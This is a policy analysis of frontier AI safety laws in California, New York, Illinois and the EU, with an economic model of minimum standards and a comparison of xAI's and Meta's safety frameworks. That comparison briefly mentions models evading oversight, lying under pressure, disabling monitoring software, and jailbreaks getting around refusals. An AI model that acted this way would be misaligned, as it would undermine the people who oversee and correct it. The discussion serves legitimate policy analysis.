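SB 53 gets most of its force from requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that a developer's commitments become legally binding once they are in its framework. Suppose the imaginary company releases a model on a Friday and its chief technology officer reviews the test results the following Monday. The company has broken the law because its framework requires that officer to review the results before release, even though SB 53 itself does not. The company's promise to commission outside testing where useful would be much harder to break, so a cautious drafter has a reason to prefer such wording.

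No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not misstate its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a company that announced a model had passed every test in its framework, when staff had skipped one, would be excused only if it honestly believed the claim and had reasonable grounds for it.

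A company can weaken its framework without anyone's permission. It must review the framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification. It also doesn't specify whether the old framework or the new one binds the company before the new one is published. For example, a company might drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 10 March while the old framework is still on its website, and publish the change on 30 March.

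With each new or substantially modified frontier model, a large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under the framework. It can put these in the model card or system card, a document that many developers already publish with a model. It must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public records requests.

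The company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. It applies to a missing or non-compliant document, a false statement, an unreported incident and a failure to follow the framework. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a framework that omits three of the ten items could count as one violation or three. The act also sets no daily penalty for delay, so on the narrowest reading, a company that published nothing would risk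 at most $1 million.

Besides the framework itself, a company that had none of this in place would need test results to summarise, someone to send the quarterly reports, and an internal channel through which staff responsible for safety can raise concerns anonymously. The act requires the company to give monthly updates to anyone who uses that channel and, normally, to share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter.

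### New York: the same list, in detail

The other three regimes build on similar ideas but differ in how closely anyone checks the result.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the text | "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten items | "describes in detail how" it "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California | "State-of-the-art" framework |
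| Who receives the framework | The public | The public; the regulator may also require a copy | The public | The EU AI Office, unredacted |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent review | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Annual compliance audit | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
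| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Governor Hochul and legislative leaders had agreed to change the RAISE Act before she signed it, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and the March 2026 amendment replaced the original article with a new one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

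The new article, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's ten items almost word for word but introduces them differently. The introductory phrase includes "in detail", so the 300-word outline would probably not comply, and "handles", which suggests that a company must already be doing something about each subject. Kodama and Chen also read the law as requiring a more detailed framework than SB 53 does.

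In New York, how much detail is enough may depend on a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the act. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks. California gave no agency this power, but New York could use it to make its minimum stricter without new legislation.

To comply in New York, a developer with no framework would have to turn each sentence of the outline into a procedure that names the tests, the pass marks and the people who act on the results. It would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. In practice, it would need staff on call who can recognise an incident and quickly decide whether to report it. It would also have to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two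 years, and would owe $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

### Illinois: the audit

Illinois went back to California's phrase, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches", so the outline would fare about as well under Illinois law as under California's. Illinois, however, also requires an outsider to check it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the annual audit as a significant new obligation in a law that otherwise largely tracks the other two.

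Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the company hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies.

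The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General (Cooley, 2026).

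Skipping the audit is itself a violation, but the audit tests compliance rather than safety. An auditor who found that the imaginary company had run its fixed set of tests, held its review and logged its transfers could sign a clean report, even if the tests were too weak to detect a dangerous model. The audit is more useful against a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, because outsiders would otherwise usually learn of the failure only from an employee or an accident.

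A company starting from nothing would therefore have to keep dated test results, minutes of release decisions and access logs, and name an executive who can show that the rest of the company follows instructions. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from the start of 2027 and will publish the names of those that file. That list should appear about a year before their frameworks are due there.

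Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A developer that writes a single document for all three will need to make it detailed enough to meet New York's wording and document its practices well enough to satisfy the auditor under Illinois's law.

### The EU Code: more detail, less of it public

Kodama and Chen list xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta declined to sign but still has to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and they may also face more requests for information. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to a clause reproduced in the Future of Life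 Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the Code's requirements for a framework in full. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. It must describe the safeguards it would need for each tier and estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier already reached. It must also justify its criteria for accepting a risk and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. The risks always include large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. SB 53's definition does not include manipulation, and the Code's cyber risk extends to attacks that humans direct.

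The Code and SB 53 differ most in what they require after a bad assessment result. Signatories to the Code commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall it. SB 53 does not require that decision. Under the Code, a company still writes its own criteria, but it must defend them to a regulator that sees the whole document.

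METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows roughly how much work a framework involves. It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, and has eight parts, with placeholders where a real company would have to supply its own reasoning. In the August 2025 version, a model reached one cyber threshold if it could solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. In the November version, METR added that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Even this example might therefore fall short of the Code, which defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice.

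Building the organisation needed to carry out a framework would take longer than writing the framework. A new signatory needs an evaluation team with enough computing power and access to versions of the model without most of its safeguards. It also needs outside evaluators for most significant releases, and Kodama and Chen note a recommendation that they get at least 20 business days with a model. The Code's suggested structure includes a board committee to oversee risk and an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. Smaller companies have simpler options. At least once a year after a model's release, the signatory must also assess whether it has followed the framework and record any failures to do so.

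Much of this stays unpublished. The AI Office gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days after the company approves it, but the signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A late adopter could therefore give the AI Office a long, specific framework and publish in California something close to the 300-word outline. SB 53's duty to comply would then cover the short document, and California's Attorney General could not use that duty to enforce promises made only in the long one.

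## The reasoning for and against a legal minimum

SB 53's supporters relied largely on an argument about competition. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the framework duty to what had been a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. His press release on the change, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the duty as a way to turn voluntary promises into law and "establish a level playing field". Some critics answered that the duty would achieve too little. Others said that it would cost small companies too much or that no state should impose it. Each position implies something different about how late adopters and their rivals would behave under the law, so evidence of their behaviour can settle part of the dispute.

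### What supporters expect

A developer that tests a model for weeks before release, or limits what the model will do for customers, can lose business to one that does neither. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warns that this competitive pressure may discourage companies from taking part in safety frameworks. It recommends incentives for developers to adopt safety practices and follow through on them, but endorses no particular bill.

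SB 53 only partly reduces the competitive advantage of being careless. A careless developer has to pay for writing a framework, running the tests it has promised and reporting the results, but it doesn't have to match a careful rival's safeguards, which probably cost far more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". The law can therefore change competition only where companies weren't doing what they claimed. If it does change competition, late adopters' spending on testing and safeguards should rise once the duty applies, and rise faster than that of similar developers outside the law.

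Anthropic argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that a legal duty would ensure that then-voluntary disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future". That December, it identified more capable models and stronger competition as the pressures that could lead companies to withdraw them. A company has most reason to drop a promise when keeping it would hurt its business, for instance when a test suggests that a profitable model is dangerous.

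The protection is narrower than Anthropic's wording suggests. A large frontier developer can't withdraw its framework, but it can remove any promise in it if it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and can go beyond those requirements. SB 53's rules on changes apply most clearly to the compliance framework, so Anthropic could arguably weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy without following them. If the law does prevent developers from quietly dropping promises, covered developers' changes should appear in dated new versions with explanations, and unexplained deletions should occur mainly in voluntary documents or at developers the law doesn't cover.

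Supporters also hoped a legal minimum would give people information they could compare. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers' average scores for openness were 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigation and 15% on their models' effects after release. Anthropic argued that mandatory disclosure would let the public tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones.

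SB 53's shared list of ten subjects helps readers find the same topic in each framework, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. One company could set its cyber threshold at a 50% score on a hacking test while another relied on a panel's judgment, and an outsider could not tell which was stricter. If the information is comparable, independent reviewers should be able to rank the covered companies' practices without guessing at missing entries, and customers or insurers should begin to use the rankings.

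### A minimum standard in numbers

Economists have a well-developed theory of legal minimum quality standards. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled firms that first pay a fixed cost to reach a certain quality and then compete on price. The minimum directly affects only the lower-quality firm, but the higher-quality firm improves too. When the lower-quality product gets better, the two products become closer substitutes and price competition intensifies, so the higher-quality firm raises its own quality to restore some of the difference.

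Suppose that 200 buyers each want at most one subscription to an AI service, and that quality means safety, measured in points. Buyers value a point at anything from nothing to $1, spread evenly over that range. Reaching a quality of q points costs a firm q² dollars however much it sells, and serving a customer costs nothing. If the stronger firm has quality H and the weaker firm has quality L, competition on price leads to:

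stronger firm's price = 2H(H − L) / (4H − L)

weaker firm's price = L(H − L) / (4H − L)

Both prices fall towards zero as the weaker firm's quality, L, approaches the stronger firm's, H. Each firm anticipates this and chooses the quality that brings it the most profit, given the other's choice. Without a law, the stronger firm settles at 25.3 points and charges $10.77, while the weaker firm settles at 4.8 points and charges $1.02. A legal minimum forces the weaker firm up to 8 points. The stronger firm then raises its quality to 26.0 points, but its price still falls to $9.73.

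*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti 2000) changes one assumption by having firms decide how much to sell, after which the market sets the price. This competition is less intense, so in the example the weaker firm chooses a higher quality to begin with, and the stronger firm has less reason to move away from it. The table compares the two cases, with each minimum about three points above the weaker firm's own choice. Dollar figures are rounded.

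| | Price competition, no minimum | Price competition, minimum of 8 | Quantity competition, no minimum | Quantity competition, minimum of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger firm's quality | 25.3 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Weaker firm's quality | 4.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Stronger firm's profit | $489 | $380 | $389 | $307 |
| Weaker firm's profit | $31 | $17 | $55 | $49 |
| Buyers' gain | $864 | $1,055 | $803 | $866 |
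| Total gain | $1,384 | $1,453 | $1,248 | $1,222 |

The minimum raises the total gain by $69 when firms compete on price and lowers it by about $25 when they compete on quantity. Valletti likewise found that any mildly restrictive minimum lowers total welfare in his model. Buyers benefit under both kinds of competition, but under quantity competition the firms lose more than the buyers gain, and the stronger firm's quality barely changes.

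The stronger firm's quality can also fall if the minimum drives the weaker firm out. Under price competition with a minimum of 10 points, the weaker firm would lose about $5, so it would leave. The stronger firm, alone in the market, would then choose 25 points, slightly fewer than it offered without any law, and charge $12.50.

Other assumptions change the results again. Pezzino modelled three firms competing on quantity and found that a minimum raised average quality, in contrast to earlier results for more than two firms competing on price. Total welfare fell if all the firms were domestic, but could rise if foreign firms entered. Kuhn (2007), in *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly*, found that when the low-quality firm dominates the market, the effect of a minimum depends on buyers' preferences. Economic theory therefore does not guarantee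 that a minimum will raise the leaders' quality.

### Which assumptions fit AI safety

The assumption that quality has a fixed cost fits AI safety fairly well. Building a team to test for biological risks costs about the same whether a model has a million users or a billion, although some safeguards, such as filtering every request, cost more as use grows.

The table also leaves out the protection of people who never bought the model, which may be the largest benefit. They would suffer most of the harm if a model caused a pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid. Ronnen points out that such benefits to others, "as in the case of safety products", strengthen the case for a minimum. Counting them could easily turn the $25 loss into a gain.

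The assumption that buyers can see quality fits AI safety badly. In the example, the stronger firm can charge more because customers know that its service has 26 points and its rival's has 8. A company choosing between two chatbots can compare their prices and programming skill in an afternoon, but it has no similar way to check whether either would help someone make a weapon. Catastrophic failures are also rare, so buyers may learn little even after years of use. If buyers can't see a safety improvement, it doesn't set the stronger firm apart from its rival, and the firm no longer has the reason to improve that Ronnen describes.

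*Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) is a better guide to such a market. Kranton models goods whose quality buyers can't observe before purchase. Firms keep quality high only if it earns them a price premium, and competition for customers can remove that premium. She suggests that industry associations may be needed to set quality standards and punish members that break them. A law can also set and enforce standards, so her model also supports a legal minimum, but it gives no reason to expect leading firms to exceed that minimum.

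The models also assume that the regulator can set a definite minimum and that everyone obeys it. SB 53 sets no numerical minimum, and compliance is far from certain. *Minimum quality standard regulation*, an economics article on enforcement, cites a finding that about 20% of child care centres broke rules such as maximum group sizes, and an estimate that 27% of Californian nursing homes failed to meet minimum staffing standards by 2003. Judging whether a developer tested a model properly is much harder for an inspector than counting children or nurses.

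It is less clear whether AI developers compete on price or quantity. They publish prices and change them often, but they have to order chips and data centres long before they know demand, and those orders limit how much they can sell.

In the example, the minimum costs the stronger firm at least $80 in profit, so a company that was simply selling visible safety should have opposed SB 53. Anthropic supported the law, perhaps because it cared about safety for its own sake or thought customers couldn't see its safety advantage. It may also have expected the law to raise its rivals' costs more than its own, since it already had most of the required documents.

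### The minimum as a new norm

A legal minimum may lead a company that has promised more than the law requires to weaken its commitments. SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A leading company may come to see its extra promises as a liability and reduce the risk by making its framework more like its rival's.

Supporters can reply that companies can still promise more elsewhere, as Anthropic does, that the act encourages disclosures better than industry best practice, and that legislators can raise the minimum later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step but says it should not be the end of American AI governance. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* held that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

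Raising the minimum could lock in outdated tests. Anthropic had warned a year earlier that testing methods go out of date within months, which would make rigid government standards counterproductive. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) likewise supports mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But a law flexible enough to avoid outdated tests can't stop a leading developer from replacing a precise promise with a vague one.

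If a legal minimum causes leading developers to weaken their frameworks, those frameworks should lose numbers, deadlines and conditions for halting a release after SB 53 passed. Comparing the texts would show whether any had been weakened, but not whether the law was responsible, because competition could have the same effect. The evidence that the law was responsible would be stronger if the cuts fell mainly in the documents it makes binding, or if companies cited legal risk when they explained the cuts.

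### Documents without changes in conduct

Some critics think the law will produce paperwork. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Independent audits and a higher maximum penalty would have helped, but according to the Assembly committee, the legislature's late changes removed the audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

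ExxonMobil's history gives some support to the objection. Its researchers projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty, as Bommasani and colleagues describe. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency isn't enough unless someone independent can check what companies disclose.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal for federal law, Khan (2026) warns that disclosure exceptions for security and trade secrets are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds. Khan proposes that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that an official settle disputes about what they may withhold.

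A safety framework can matter even if nobody routinely inspects it. Employees can check what the company has promised and recognize a breach, and SB 53 protects some of those who report one. Prosecutors can also point to a specific promise and try to prove that the company broke it.

If the paperwork objection is right, late adopters should produce documents with all the required headings but barely change their testing, staffing and release decisions. Independent reviewers' scores for published policies should rise much more than their scores for actual risk assessment. Evidence against the objection would include delayed releases, stronger safeguards after bad test results, or successful enforcement against a company that broke its framework.

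### The cost to smaller companies

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that large companies with hundreds of lawyers can absorb compliance costs that would be onerous for a start-up without a general counsel. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has an interest in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also argue that assessing catastrophic risks may draw money and staff away from routine safety problems that affect more people.

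Compliance is partly a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If a framework, its tests and the reporting cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 2% of it on compliance, and one with $20 billion spends 0.05%.

Perault and Ramaswamy's argument is weaker against the final framework laws, whose $500 million revenue threshold excludes small start-ups. They wrote in September 2025, before New York replaced its original test with that threshold, and their other main examples were broader measures on algorithmic discrimination in California and Colorado. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against burdens that unfairly favour incumbents, and SB 53's exemption for smaller developers follows that advice.

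A narrower version of the objection still stands. Khan calls audits and pre-release tests a "tollbooth" that start-ups would meet on reaching the frontier. SB 53 requires neither, but Illinois requires audits, and a company close to the revenue threshold might find the full set of duties expensive. If these costs entrench incumbents, we would expect fewer new companies to reach the frontier, and developers near the threshold to sell themselves to larger companies, abandon large training runs or blame compliance for slower growth. Some might also deliberately stay under a threshold, though outsiders would find this hard to detect. Anyone looking for these signs would also have to separate the effect of compliance costs from that of chip costs, which are far higher and already keep out most newcomers.

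### State rules in a national market

Perault and Ramaswamy also make a constitutional argument. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce in ways "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that regulates how farmers keep pigs if the pork is sold in the state. Farmers could follow the rule everywhere, separate their production for California or leave the state's market.

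A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has fewer options because it can't reliably keep the model out of a state. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that such a developer could face liability in New York even if it forbade using the model there. The Trump administration shares the general objection to state rules. CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

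The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies already do with other rules. The three state laws are very similar, so complying with the second and third should add only a modest cost. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for SB 53 and other requirements, which is consistent with following a common standard.

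In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer argued that lawmakers in California and New York should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. If companies adopt the strictest state's rule everywhere, compliance is cheaper, but that does not answer his objection, because residents of the other states live under a rule that their own legislators never passed.

If the market burden is serious, we would expect developers to write different frameworks for different states, delay model releases in some, or withdraw altogether. Courts might also find that the costs outweigh the local benefits. A single framework used nationwide would suggest that the burden is small, whatever one thinks of California's authority.

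### What a federal law would do to the minimum

Congress could end the dispute over state authority by passing a federal law that preempts, or overrides, the state laws. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework must do this because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Late adopters might then face a higher or lower minimum, depending on what replaced the state laws.

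OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026, the proposal that Khan examines, would write the common elements of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preempt the states. Late adopters across the country would need a public framework and an annual independent audit. They would also have to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, before release. On paper, this minimum would be higher than California's, though the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline.

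Khan's main worry is that preemption could take effect before the federal tests and auditors are ready, leaving companies with neither state duties nor working federal ones. This would matter most for late adopters, since early adopters had detailed frameworks before any law required them. Congress could reduce the risk by starting the framework duty immediately, which Khan considers feasible because SB 53, the EU Code and the companies' own documents already provide templates.

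Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The draft's frontier requirements cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A late adopter would therefore still have disclosure duties while the state laws were preempted.

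It might also face a stricter test. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as a defined term, a concept SB 53 lacks. If the independent verifiers applied the term, they could judge whether a company's safeguards were strong enough as well as whether it had kept its promises.

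A federal law that copied only SB 53 and then preempted the states would lower the minimum, because late adopters would escape New York's requirement for detail and Illinois's audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to rule this out. Its paper *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that state frontier laws should be preempted only if the federal law meets a set of minimum conditions, and that even then it should displace only the specific functions that Congress takes over.

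The November 2026 elections made Congress more likely to consider stricter proposals, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favour a light-touch law. Such a law could set a federal minimum close to California's, without the stricter New York and Illinois provisions that late adopters are due to face in 2027 and 2028.

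## Company documents before and after the law took effect

The five late adopters that pass SB 53's revenue test (xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA) each had a framework before the law took effect. Shortly before that date, METR's index listed an update only for xAI. By mid-2026, Meta and Microsoft had also revised their frameworks, and xAI had revised its own twice more.

Comparing a company's documents from before and after the law took effect shows what changed, but not whether the law caused the change. During the same period, the EU Code of Practice was introduced, new models came out, and Meta put new people in charge of AI. The wording of the documents helps to separate these influences. For example, the threshold of 10^26 operations comes from the American state laws, and the term "harmful manipulation" comes from the EU Code. A company that uses a law's phrase almost certainly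 considered that law, though it might have made the same change without it.

### xAI's December framework

xAI (2025) meant its February draft to apply only to future models that were not yet in development, and planned an updated version within three months. The finished *Risk Management Framework* took six, and xAI (2025) dated it 20 August. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* in its place and declared near the top that the new document complied with the act.

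Most of the December text is unchanged from August. xAI copied the act's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote and attached an annex on training data, which a different California law requires. The other new material is about 200 words. A footnote and a page number from the August file appear in the middle of a sentence about a biology test, which suggests that somebody edited the old document in a hurry.

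Nearly all the additions correspond to items on SB 53's list. xAI now cites NIST's risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and commits to considering them in annual reviews. It lists encryption, access controls and real-time monitoring as protections for model weights. Its "risk owners", unnamed employees responsible for particular risks, must now carry out periodic audits and watch for critical incidents. Reviews before deployment cover test results and the effectiveness of safeguards. Incidents and the launch of major new capabilities now also trigger an update to the framework.

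These passages are short. The entire procedure for internal use reads: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." xAI doesn't specify who conducts the review, which tests they use or what result would stop the rollout. This may be enough to satisfy SB 53, but it gives an employee or a prosecutor very little to check.

When xAI adopted the act's definition, it also lowered its casualty threshold. In August it had focused on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. The act's figure is 50 deaths or serious injuries. No test or safeguard in either document depends on the number, so the change probably had little practical effect.

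The law's influence is clearer in xAI's framework than in any other late adopter's document. xAI named the act, published the framework two days before the deadline and added little that the act doesn't mention. The framework has more of the required headings than the earlier version, but its tests are much the same.

### What xAI's two numbers would let through

xAI's August and December frameworks contain the same two numerical criteria for deploying a model and the same promise to add further thresholds. xAI added none in the four months between them.

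Under one of xAI's criteria, a model is fit for deployment only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, to develop the internal set of restricted and harmless questions.

A model that answered 49 out of 1,000 would therefore pass, and the average could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the set contains 500 restricted questions, 20 on each of 25 topics. A model that answered every question on one topic and refused all the others would score 20 out of 500, or 4%, and would pass with no protection on that topic.

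Users can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts would be

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, which lowers the user's chances. Someone who uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, may succeed much more than 5% of the time. xAI doesn't specify whether its test includes such prompts.

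The other criterion is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that xAI uses to measure loss-of-control risk. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. A perfectly honest model that was willing to disable its monitoring software would also pass, because MASK doesn't test for that. AI Lab Watch's critique of the August version, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model pursues harmful aims that its developer did not intend.

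Neither number covers cyberattacks. In both versions, xAI relied on training its models to refuse plainly criminal requests, citing outside testers' finding that the models were less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. The company was still working out which steps of a cyberattack it could usefully block.

The two criteria were weak, but they were the most definite commitments in the document. Since SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, California's Attorney General could have used them against xAI if the company had released a model that answered 1 in 10 restricted questions. But xAI would have had a defence, because both versions allow that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies.

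A company that says it "may" do something doesn't break a promise if it never does it. Leaving out the annex, "may" appears 30 times in xAI's August framework and 31 times in the December one. Many of these uses are harmless, such as the remark that language models may lie under pressure. But 16 in each version describe xAI's own possible actions, and xAI did not change any of them to "will" when SB 53 arrived. For example, if xAI learns of an imminent catastrophe, it "may" notify the police, cut off the accounts involved and shut the system down. Some discretion is reasonable in an unpredictable emergency, but xAI also says only that it "may" publish its test results.

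### xAI's June 2026 version

xAI revised the framework again with effect from 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. This time the vocabulary is European. xAI (2026) writes of "systemic risk" and cites the EU Code, whose safety chapter it has signed, as the source for its four main risk areas. Harmful manipulation joins the list alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

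In some respects this is the strongest version so far. xAI promises to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year, and to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The December framework had no such rule, and SB 53 doesn't require one. In December xAI described its security as sufficient to stop a motivated thief who had no government backing, but the new security goal must also account for state-sponsored attackers and insiders.

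The section on cyberattacks has changed even more. xAI used to reassure readers that its models fell short of human professionals. It now accepts that frontier models can already give hackers meaningful help, and it lists filters and monitoring of live use among its defences. This change is at least as likely to be due to better models as to either law.

But xAI also removed a good deal:

- Both numerical criteria are gone, along with the names of the tests behind them. xAI still refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins, but the public text doesn't give any.
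- The statement that the framework complies with SB 53 is gone, and so is the act's definition of catastrophic risk.
- The sentence on reviewing internal use has disappeared. A broader rule about acceptable risk covers "use of the model" without mentioning use inside the company.
- xAI no longer describes outside organisations testing its models. The December version had cited independent assessments of their hacking ability and named several bodies that helped with biological risks.
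- Employees no longer have a written promise of anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, although "employee escalation" is now one of the ways xAI may learn of an incident.

The last of these deletions matters least, because SB 53 protects staff who report certain dangers whatever their employer's framework contains. The others concern thresholds, third parties and internal use, which are all on California's list of required topics. xAI's public text now covers them less well than it did the day before the law took effect.

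The June document has the same title as the December one and presumably replaces it. If the December version remains in force for California, xAI is still bound by the two numbers. xAI may have removed them because it now gives its detailed risk tiers only to the EU AI Office, as the Code allows. It may also have wanted fewer precise promises that a prosecutor could enforce. The June document contains no change log or explanation. SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, but xAI could have published one separately.

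### Meta's second version

Meta revised its framework later and much more thoroughly than xAI had in December. Meta (2025) had presented version 1.1, dated 3 February 2025, as a response to the Seoul commitments. The change log in version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect.

If the law covered Meta from January, the company began the year with a framework that had no process for critical safety incidents and very little on internal use, unless it had a separate compliance document. But Meta may have become a frontier developer only later, when it started a large enough training run for its Muse models, so the delay doesn't prove that it broke the law.

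Meta doesn't name SB 53 in version 2, but some of the wording matches the act's. One test for "Frontier AI" is whether Meta trained the model with at least 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A passage on drones and robots describes harm with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. New York copied California's definitions, so Meta could have taken the words from either law, though only California's was in force.

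#### Loss of control, and some numbers

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 adds loss of control, which the act also treats as a catastrophic risk. For this risk, Meta looks for two failures that could come before a disaster: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor the model while it operates. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow.

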